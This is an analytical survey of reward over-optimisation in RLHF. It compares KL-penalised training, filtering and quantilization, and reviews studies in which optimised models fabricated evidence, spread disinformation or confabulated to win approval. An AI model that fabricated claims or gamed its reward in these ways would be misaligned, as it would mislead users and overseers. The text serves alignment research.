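In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mixtures of mathematical data that included worked solutions in several recognisable formats. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on school-level word problems. In one run, the model was writing almost all its answers in a single format before it had finished its first pass through the problems. This closely resembles putting all the weight on one skill. The format that took over was usually the most accurate one, but not always. When the researchers doubled one dataset's share of the mixture, the model settled on that dataset's format, although another had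 been more accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell. In the three-skill model, by contrast, the skill with the highest average reward always takes over. A larger KL penalty preserved some of the other formats with little loss of accuracy.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a less drastic effect in *Select and Improve*. They taught models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the starting number, backwards from the result, or both. Working forwards is the natural method when the puzzle asks for the result, and working backwards is natural when it asks for the starting number. At first, a model that had learned both methods chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles then raised its accuracy to at least 95%, mostly because it learned which method suited each kind of puzzle. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at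 around 50% or 60%, and the researchers saw no new methods emerge.

So a network does not need to use one fixed set of weights for every question. The two experiments may differ only because the word problems were all of one kind, so a single format could work for all of them. If training on approval works like the puzzle experiment, A could keep its weight on questions where a true answer is also the most persuasive, and C would take over on the rest. This is milder than a total loss of truth, but the questions C would take over are the ones where the overseer's judgement is least reliable.

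### Training and filtering for persuasion

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, ran an experiment similar to Marks's example on real models. They had language models act as prosecutors in 1,221 cases based on historical trials at the Old Bailey in London, each with a fixed list of evidence. Another model played a juror and reported its probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

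100 steps of reinforcement learning increased the smaller main model's average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 against a juror whose belief began at 10%. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

This looks like C taking over, but a further analysis by Wei and colleagues complicates that interpretation. They labelled the persuasion strategies in 8,800 arguments and measured how strongly each strategy was associated with the juror's final belief, after adjusting for the case, the model and the prompt. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with success, and training had increased these the most. Some honest strategies, such as appeals to logic, were also positively associated with success.

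A filter for persuasive arguments would therefore probably have favoured fabrication as well. The three-skill model cannot represent this, because its slope is never negative. The failure may be due more to a bad correlation that existed before training than to training breaking a good one. One weakness in the evidence is that the same model played the juror and labelled the strategies, so errors in its labels could be related to what persuaded it.

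*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated sales, elections and social media. On social media, optimising models for engagement raised engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. This shows that such optimisation can make models less truthful, but not whether filtering would have prevented it.

Marks doubted that his example had much to do with the over-optimisation that people observe in RLHF, because over-optimisation also occurs with best-of-n, whereas in his model harder filtering only makes the average answer truer.

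*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which filtering made answers less accurate. British adults discussed political issues with language models meant to change their minds. In one condition, the model generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a reward model trained on earlier conversations selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For two Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The filter did not change the persuading model's weights, so by Garrabrant's test the loss of accuracy was not causal Goodhart.

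Training may reduce accuracy by more than this. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.50 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI has not published how it trained the two versions, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether reinforcement learning was responsible.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Persuasion did rise with the number of factual claims, true or false, and filtering added about one per conversation. A reply with more claims can contain more true ones and still be less accurate overall. The single quantity T does not distinguish the number of true claims from the share of claims that are true, so whether filtering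 reduced truth here depends on which of the two is meant.

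## Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base model

Most RLHF includes a KL penalty, though neither Jenner's pair nor Marks's three skills did. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, KL distance from a reference model is the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. With this penalty, the ideal result of training has an exact formula. Buck Shlegeris used this formula to question davidad's third step, the claim that reinforcement learning breaks the correlations between what raters base their ratings on and what they want.

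### The optimum

Let r(y) be the score of an answer y, π₀(y) its probability under the base model and π(y) its probability under the trained model. Training with a penalty of weight β tries to maximise

J(π) = (average of r(y) under π) − β D(π‖π₀).

The distribution with the highest J is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into J cancels π₀ and leaves

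J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π = π*.

Suppose the base model answers a hard question with "I don't know" 90% of the time and with an impressive but made-up answer 10% of the time, and raters score the made-up answer one point higher. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a made-up answer by e, about 2.7, which raises its share to 23%. At β = 0.5 the share is 45%, and at β = 0.2 it is 94%. The penalty limits how much the raters' mistake changes the model, but does not correct the mistake.

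Two answers with the same score get the same multiplier, so their relative odds stay the same as in the base model. So does E[V | U = u], the average true value among answers with a given score. Filtering also preserves this average because it chooses answers by their scores alone, but shifting only the score in Jenner's pair does not. A model that reaches the optimum is a reweighted version of the base model, so its failures are not causal by Garrabrant's test.

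### Training as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as Bayes's rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). Bayes's rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. Here, the base model is the prior and exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood.

The paper uses a score r(y) that is never positive, such as the logarithm of the probability that a text y is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r(y)) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the base model's texts given that the text is inoffensive. A filter produces exactly the same distribution if it draws a text from the base model, keeps it with probability exp(r(y)), and otherwise draws again.

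Korbak and colleagues treat filtering and penalised training as two ways to approximate the same kind of target distribution. Filtering draws samples from the target, while training adjusts the network's weights to bring its output distribution as close to the target as possible, a method called *variational inference*. They separate the choice of target from the quality of the approximation, which helps to locate the disagreement. Davidad's first step, that raters are systematically wrong, concerns the target and is also a problem for filtering. If training has a KL penalty, his third step must be a claim about the approximation.

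Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the score measures exactly what people want. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*. They cite work on translation, summarisation and story generation in which models trained to maximise a reward became less fluent and less varied.

### The cost of each change in the Gaussian pair

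In Jenner's pair, the score X and the true value Y have a correlation of 0.8, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the bell curve for X by exp(X/β) moves its mean to 1/β without changing its width, so a β of about 0.31 raises the average X to 3.24. The relation between Y and X stays the same, so Y averages 0.8 × 3.24 = 2.59, as it does under selection.

Moving a normal distribution by δ standard deviations costs δ²/2 nats of KL divergence, so this change costs 3.24²/2 = 5.25 nats. Moving X alone costs more, because it also leaves every Y 2.59 lower than its X would predict. The noise around that prediction has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the gap is 4.32 standard deviations and costs another 9.33 nats. The total is 14.6. The same calculation works for the other changes that training might make:

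| What training raises until X averages 3.24 | Average Y | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| X alone, through causes that do not affect Y | 0 | 14.6 |
| X, with Y following as in the base distribution (the penalised optimum) | 2.59 | 5.25 |
| A cause that affects X and Y equally | 3.24 | 5.8 |
| Y, where Y causes X | 4.05 | 8.2 |

At β = 0.31, the objective J is 1.62 for the optimum, 0 for the base model and −1.26 for moving X alone this far. This last, harmful change therefore scores lower on J than not training at all. But the two changes that improve Y more than selection does also incur a larger penalty than the optimum. The penalty keeps the result close to the base model's correlation, whether or not that is best for the true value.

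Shlegeris claimed only that the joint distribution of score and true value determines whether penalised training or filtering does worse at a given level of reward, not that the two methods give the same results. Their results can differ because the methods can spread scores differently around the same average. Both can bring the average score to 3.24, but the scores have a standard deviation of 1 at the penalised optimum and about 0.35 for the best of 1,000 draws.

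Suppose every answer that scores above 4 is worthless. About 22% of the answers at the penalised optimum would then be worthless, compared with 3% of the filtered answers. If the worthless answers were instead those scoring between 3 and 3.5, the shares would be 20% and 53% respectively. The methods don't determine which case is more realistic.

### Whether training reaches the optimum

Davidad had thought the only KL penalty in RLHF was the local one in proximal policy optimisation, which discourages large changes in a single update but allows the total distance from the base model to grow. When he learned that developers also penalise that distance, he felt "slightly better about RLHF now, but not much".

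He agreed that minimising KL divergence while requiring every answer to exceed a score threshold would in theory be equivalent to filtering. But he expected gradient descent to collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs before the penalty took effect. The collapse would be hard to reverse, because an answer the model no longer produces gets no further feedback. LawrenceC replied that a larger penalty would solve this.

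Davidad thought that in the objective developers use, a tiny β gives no protection from causal Goodhart and a huge β leaves the model hardly responding to feedback, so choosing β means trading helpfulness against protection. This trade-off doesn't appear at the optimum in the Gaussian pair, where the average Y is 0.8 times the average X at every β above zero. It would have to come from training that falls short of the optimum.

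Training can fall short of the optimum if the network cannot represent it. This happens in Marks's three-skill model, where he said that adding a small penalty would not make much difference. Paul Christiano thought that, with a KL penalty, such a mismatch between reinforcement learning and conditioning can arise only from a capability limit of this kind.

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that the average reward in real training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues mention this pattern, which their account does not yet explain. The optimum in the Gaussian pair follows it, since X = √(2 × KL), but so does moving X alone, with a gain 40% smaller at any given KL. We therefore cannot use this pattern to determine which kind of change training makes.

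*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian result describes what training converges to. It adds that, in practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the base model. Stopping early does not guarantee the direction of that movement.

Other evidence suggests that the penalty can matter a lot. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), penalised training on an ordinary reward model produced a much better model than unpenalised training. When the reward model was designed not to overrate unfamiliar answers, unpenalised training produced the better model. The penalty seems to have compensated for errors in the ordinary reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues similarly that KL control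 limits the damage from a faulty proxy without repairing it. It also cites two 2025 projects that trained models to reason without a KL penalty, one of them using rewards computed by fixed rules.

### One bad sentence in a million

LawrenceC accepted Shlegeris's argument only for scores without huge upward errors. He imagined a million normal sentences with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000. If the base model produces each sentence equally often, a filter that keeps scores above 99 leaves about 10,000 normal sentences and the adversarial one, so it returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 times.

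At the penalised optimum, the bad sentence has a weight of exp(100,000/β), while a typical normal sentence has a weight of about exp(50/β). The million normal sentences outweigh the bad one only if exp(99,950/β) is less than a million, which requires a β above about 7,200. But at that β, the odds of the best normal sentence relative to the worst rise by less than 1.5%, and the average score of the normal sentences rises only from 50 to 50.1, compared with 99.5 under filtering.

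The outcome is also very sensitive to β. The model produces the bad sentence 99.8% of the time at β = 5,000 and 2% of the time at β = 10,000. Matching the filter's rate of one in 10,000 requires a β of about 21,700, which barely changes the normal sentences. LawrenceC thought it very tricky, if not impossible, to choose a β that improves the reward without producing the bad sentence repeatedly.

The two methods differ so much here because a filter uses only the order of the scores, while the penalised optimum also depends on their size. The filter treats a score of 100,000 the same as a score of 101. Clipping the scores, which LawrenceC mentions as an exception, removes most of the difference between the methods. If every score above 100 counts as 100, then at β = 1 the average score is about 99 and the bad sentence appears once in 10,000 times, much as it does with the filter.

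Filtering does have this advantage, but it is different from the one davidad described. The bad sentence was already in the base distribution with its false score, and training only makes it more frequent. The failure is extremal because the false score is far outside the ordinary range.

### Scores with heavy tails

In LawrenceC's example, one enormous error is enough to defeat the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with no upper limit on their size. They write the proxy as U = V + error, where V is the true value. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), with a > 0, as t grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and normal distributions are light-tailed.

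They prove that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a model can have an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base model as small as you like. To construct such a model, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. Scores above t add at least about (c/t) × t = c to the average, however large t is. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln[1/P(U > t)], where P(U > t) is the base model's chance of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

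For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. The base model then averages 1.5 and scores above 10,000 once in a trillion answers. A model that does so once in a thousand answers averages about 16.5, with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.02 nats. A second model that scores above a million once in 100,000 answers has the same average, but its divergence is only 0.0003 nats. In the Gaussian pair, a divergence of 0.02 nats would raise the average score by just 0.2. Someone who read 1,000 answers from the second model would have about a 1% chance of seeing anything unusual.

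If the true value is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in its average. The proxy can therefore rise without limit while the true value stays where it was in the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The theorem does not require the error to be independent of the true value.

It shows that such models exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, and the true value could then still rise. They are more worried about setups that adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a fixed level. There, a model can keep raising its reward by making rare exploits more extreme, and it can make room for them within the fixed KL divergence by giving up some of the quality of its ordinary answers.

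If the error and the true value are instead light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then the average true value at the optimum grows without limit as β falls to zero. The weight exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) × exp(error/β), so when the error and the true value are independent, the true value gets the same reweighting as if training had rewarded it directly. The tails need to be thinner than every exponential, as a normal distribution's are. With an exactly exponential tail, Z is infinite once β is small enough, and no optimum exists.

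Filtering has the same two regimes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then the average true value among answers scoring above t returns to the base average as t grows. If the error's tail is thinner than every exponential, that average rises without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post on the selection version, explains the difference by how much each further step into the tail reduces the probability. Given that a normal variable is at least 4 standard deviations above its mean, the chance that it is at least 5 above is less than 1%. A high total is therefore more likely to come from a moderate amount of both true value and error than from an extreme amount of either. With heavy tails, each further step reduces the probability by a smaller proportion, so a very high total is nearly always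 due to one extreme component.

Since selection alone can produce the failure, it is not causal, and the post treats it as regressional.

Independence between the error and the true value matters even when the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is a standard normal variable, and the error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Nearly all the very high scores come from answers with a true value between −1 and 1, because only those answers can have a large error. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value among the high scorers tends to 0. It tends to 1, since a higher true value within that range makes an extreme score more likely, but either way it stops rising. If the error had the same spread at every true value, the average would rise without limit, so removing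 the error from the best answers makes the outcome of strong selection much worse.

### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random text and the larger model's scores on the chat model's text looked roughly normally distributed. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous.

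Random samples provide little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would score highly. The best one scored only a few points above the chat model's average, and the chat model would almost never have written it (its log-probability was about −1,340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The policies in the theorem gain far more reward for much less divergence.

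This is decent evidence that these models were not heavy-tailed enough for catastrophic Goodhart, but there were only two, both fairly small, and the search could reach only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. A light-tailed score also suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues expect heavy tails to be more of a risk for future rewards based on real-world outcomes, such as profit from trading shares. Clipping that profit would remove an agent's incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

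The theorem rules out over-optimisation when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, yet Gao and colleagues had observed it. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on the true value, so that answers that exploit the reward model also tend to be worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### A penalty for extreme odds

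Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with the *Rényi divergence* of order α, for α greater than 1:

D_α(π‖π₀) = ln(average of [π(y)/π₀(y)]^(α−1) under π) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Higher orders penalise a model much more heavily for making a few answers enormously more likely. The order-2 divergence, for instance, is a simple function of the χ² divergence. In the power-law example, raising the frequency of scores above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand gives a KL divergence of 0.02 nats but an order-2 divergence of 13.8 nats. Moving the threshold up to a million increases the order-2 divergence to 18.4 nats instead of reducing it.

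Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed budget of Rényi divergence limits how far the average score can rise, provided the chance that the score exceeds t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some θ above zero. Many heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition, though power laws do not. They also show that the score under best-of-n grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ), so best-of-n cannot raise the score as sharply as a KL penalty permits. Both results limit the proxy score but do not guarantee any gain in true value. When errors are heavy-tailed, the score under best-of-n can rise slowly while the answers end up no better than the base model's.

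Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each training score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising, while the stronger reward model's score rose at first and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger reward model's score typically rose and levelled off.

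Zhang and colleagues made these tails artificially and do not claim that ordinary reward models have them. Their evaluator was another reward model, not a person. But the experiment isolates the effect of the scores' size. Raising the scores to a power does not change their order, so best-of-n would have chosen the same answers at every power.

### Quantilizers

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 while a research fellow at MIRI, is one of Garrabrant's remedies for extremal Goodhart. A *q-quantilizer* picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by the proxy. No output can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The expected value of any non-negative measure of harm can therefore be at most 1/q times what it was, even if nobody has thought of that harm or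 measured it.

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy value of any method with the same guarantee. If no output's probability may increase by more than a factor of 1/q, the best strategy is to increase the probabilities of the highest-ranked outputs by that full factor until they sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

LawrenceC pointed out in the 2022 discussion that best-of-n approximates a quantilizer. Choosing the highest-scoring of n draws makes an output at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, so best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q. The penalised optimum multiplies an output's probability by exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which has no fixed limit unless the scores do. LawrenceC added that KL-penalised training is also optimal against the set of errors that leave the true reward function close enough to the proxy. Which guarantee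 is more useful depends on whether the proxy is slightly wrong everywhere or badly wrong in a few places.

In the Gaussian pair, a quantilizer that chooses from the top one in 640 outputs reaches an average score of 3.24. The average true value is again 2.59. The KL divergence is ln 640, or about 6.5 nats, compared with 5.25 for the penalised optimum. The quantilizer is therefore further from the base model, but it makes no output more than 640 times as likely as the base model does.

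According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly, because ten separate choices by a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution being fairly safe. *when to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that people may forget some possible failures when writing a reward function, but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. If a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base model, a 0.01-quantilizer raises this to at most one in 10 million. But davidad worried about impressive confabulations, which language models produce often. If 5% of the base model's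 answers are confabulations and raters like them best, every answer from a 0.01-quantilizer could be one.

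## Concentrating on answers the model is sure will be approved

Shlegeris's argument about the KL penalty describes the ideal result of training, which a model can reach only if it learns how the overseer would score every answer. Another commenter in the 2022 thread questioned whether a model would learn this, since it sees the overseer's verdict on only a few answers and probably won't generalise the reward perfectly to the rest. How it generalises depends on its internal parameters, and models with different parameters can write exactly the same text before training. The commenter cited Sam Marks's three skills as an illustration, and was fairly confident about the problem for Bayesian learners in general, but had no idea whether it applied to transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Transformers generalise text prediction quite well, so they might generalise approval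 well too.

The commenter then gave an example, which they called "idle speculation", only to illustrate how optimisation pressure could break a desirable correlation. The exponential weighting in the penalised optimum might favour answers the model is confident the overseer will like over answers it is less sure about. Training would then concentrate on the surest answers, which might not be the best.

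The suggestion doesn't depend on imperfect learning, though. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth one point and a thumbs-down nothing. An answer's average score is then its chance of approval, so it can average 0.95 only if approval is nearly certain. A model that predicted these chances exactly would still favour the answers most likely to be approved, because they have the highest average scores.

A model can be sure that raters will approve an answer that doesn't sound confident. For example, advice to see a doctor may be heavily hedged and still please nearly every rater. A bold claim about a disputed question may divide raters. A confident tone does make approval more likely when raters like boldness, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work reporting that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

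### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are made up. A model gives three kinds of answer to a hard question:

| Kind of answer | Share of the base model's answers | Chance of approval | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but unfamiliar | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Familiar and polished | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| The rest | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Assume that approval does not depend on correctness within each kind. Across all three kinds together, approval is still a useful sign of correctness, with a correlation of 0.17, since 58% of approved answers are correct, compared with 41% of rejected answers.

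Penalised training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(approval chance/β) and rescales. Filtering keeps an answer only if it wins a set number of independent approvals. The table lists the results in order of the average chance that one more rater would approve:

| Method | Average chance of approval | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Filtering, one approval | 0.60 | 0.58 |
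| Training, β = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Training, β = 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Filtering, three approvals | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Training, β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Filtering, ten approvals | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Training, β = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

Under both methods, correctness rises and then falls as the pressure increases. Mild pressure mostly removes answers that are neither sound nor polished, which are the worst ones. Once few of those remain, approval can only increase further by replacing sound answers with polished ones. At β = 0.05, 98% of the answers are polished, and the model is correct less often than before training.

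At equal approval, the two methods give similar results. Training with a β of about 0.08 reaches the same approval as a filter that requires ten approvals, and 46% of answers are correct in both cases. In the middle of the range, filtering does somewhat better. Requiring three approvals gives 64% correct answers, while training to the same approval gives 59%.

This gap comes from the scale of the score. The account by Korbak and colleagues implies that training would exactly match a filter requiring k approvals if its score were the logarithm of the approval chance and β were 1/k. The logarithm enlarges the step from 0.3 to 0.7 relative to the step from 0.7 to 0.95, so the worst answers disappear before the polished ones dominate.

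Favouring answers the model is sure will be approved can break a correlation, as the commenter said. After training at β = 0.1, the correlation between approval and correctness is −0.12, and approved answers are correct less often than rejected ones. But filtering for ten approvals also makes the correlation negative, at −0.10. Both methods only reweight the base model's answers, so the failure is not causal. It is closer to extremal Goodhart, because approval correlates with correctness over most of the range but not at the top.

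A developer could easily filter strictly enough to cause this failure, since about one answer in 15 gets ten approvals.

The result depends on the 0.4 in the first table. If 95% of the polished answers were correct, more pressure would only help. The example assumes, but doesn't show, that the answers raters approve most reliably are mediocre.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

Some evidence suggests that raters favour familiar answers for reasons other than quality. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling and attributed the loss of variety in trained models partly to the raters. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they found that annotators tend to favour responses that a base model rates as more probable, even when the responses are matched on correctness. The matching matters because common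 statements may be true more often, which would give raters a good reason to prefer them. The researchers called the remaining preference *typicality bias*.

A more accurate reward model does not remove this bias. If raters prefer typical text, a perfect estimate of their preferences includes that preference, and collecting more ratings only measures it more precisely.

The formula for the penalised optimum shows what such a bias would do. Suppose the score of an answer y is its quality q(y) plus a bonus of α ln π₀(y) for being likely under the base model. The optimum is then proportional to

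π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β).

Among equally good answers, the base model's preferences become sharper. If the base model is twice as likely to produce one phrasing of a correct answer as another, and α = 0.1, the likelier phrasing becomes four times as common as the other at β = 0.1 and 32 times as common at β = 0.025.

Filtering on the same score has a similar effect. If the base model always uses one of the two phrasings, best-of-five returns the rarer one only when all five draws contain it, which happens one time in 243. So a loss of variety does not show that training has done anything selection would not.

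Several studies have measured this loss of diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Liu traced it to *preference optimisation*, which trains a model on human choices between answers. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, preserved diversity. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, reduced it. After this training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, each received answers that all meant essentially the same thing.

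This fits the idea that training concentrates on a few safe answers, but it is weak evidence that the answers became less accurate, because a model that knows the answer to a factual question should give the same one every time. To test the commenter's suggestion, we would need to know how often the answers that remained were correct, and how often the ones that disappeared were.

Repetition also has causes other than approval. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models' output can vary *more* than the text it should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

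Training may only make the lost answers rarer, which reweights the base distribution, or it may remove the model's ability to produce them, which changes the process. The difference matters for the causal question, and Verbalized Sampling gives some indication of which is happening. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. This requires no further training, so any variety it recovers was still available in the model.

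The special prompt may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request to list all the answers, on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers per question, the plain request covered 92% of the possible answers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 93% for GPT-4o. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89% and 78%. So these models had kept most of the alternatives for simple questions, even though a single request returns only one of them. That looks more like reweighting than damage to the process, but results from simple lists are weak evidence about long arguments or difficult advice.

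### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

Davidad's example of a bad correlation was that people approve of an impressive confabulation much more than of "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a related argument about automatic grading. In one example, they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

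Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors begin in pretraining, even if the training text contains no mistakes. A language model can be used to classify statements as true or false, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice this classifier's error rate, under conditions that they expect pretrained models to meet. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no classifier can recognise the right one without having seen it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

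Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most grading discourages this. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess has some chance of a point and "I don't know" has none, so abstaining is never the best response, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and under the benchmark's rubric "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a made-up fact.

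Kalai and colleagues present a proof and a survey of scoring rules, but they do not measure how much guessing the grading causes. They also note that RLHF and similar methods have reduced some kinds of false statements, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which is evidence against the assumption that familiar falsehoods always win approval.

Guessing also differs from the mechanism the commenter described. A model that guesses a birthday at random has one chance in 365 of being right, so it is far from sure of its reward, though it is sure that "I don't know" would earn nothing. This difference matters under a KL penalty. At β = 0.05, a guess with one chance in 365 becomes only 6% more likely relative to "I don't know", while a guess with an even chance becomes about 22,000 times more likely. At the penalised optimum, a model would therefore say "I don't know" about as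 often as the base model does when it has almost no chance of guessing correctly.

Real training may not be this selective because models generalise imperfectly, which was the commenter's first point. The model has only a limited number of graded questions from which to learn when to guess, and it may simply learn to guess more.

In another constructed example, half of the questions are answerable, and the model's guesses at them are right half the time. The other half are hopeless, and its guesses at them are always wrong. The base model answers 80% of the answerable questions and 20% of the hopeless ones, and otherwise says "I don't know", so its choice to answer is some evidence that it knows. Its average score is 0.20, and 40% of the answers it gives are correct.

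Suppose training can change only the model's general willingness to answer. The model then scores highest by answering every question. Its average score rises to 0.25, but only 25% of its answers are now correct, and whether it answers no longer indicates whether it knows the answer. The share of all questions it answers wrongly rises from 30% to 75%.

This failure is causal because training raised the score by making the model more willing to answer, without teaching it any facts, which broke a correlation that existed beforehand. A filter that uses the same grading does much better. If it keeps the higher-scoring of two responses and breaks ties at random, the average score is 0.32, and 22% of questions get a wrong answer. On hopeless questions, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so the filter doesn't favour wrong answers.

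The comparison is limited because the filter needs a grader that can check each new response. Automatic tests can do this for code, but for most questions, anyone who can grade the answer already knows it. The comparison also assumes a single setting for willingness, but a model might learn which questions are worth a guess, since reinforcement learning taught the models in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments which method suited each kind of arithmetic puzzle.

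Kalai and colleagues propose changing the grading instead. Each question would state a confidence target t. A wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" would still score zero. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of one point, and a target of 0.9 means a penalty of nine. (For a target of 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) They want existing benchmarks to adopt such targets, because adding a few hallucination tests would not outweigh all the benchmarks that reward guessing.

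In the example with hopeless questions, a one-point penalty would give a model that always answers an average score of −0.5 and the base model an average of −0.1, so training would no longer make the model answer everything.

The proposal depends on a grader that knows the right answer, and it could make matters worse if a rater's approval replaced the answer key. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, a target of 0.75 would give the sound answers, which are correct 90% of the time, an average score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. The model would therefore score better by saying "I don't know" than by giving them. The polished answers, which are correct 40% of the time, would average 0.8, so the grading would encourage them.

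### Rewards that account for uncertainty

A single score from a reward model does not show whether the answer is one the model can score reliably or one unlike anything in its training data. Many researchers therefore propose *pessimism*, which lowers the reward where the model is uncertain.

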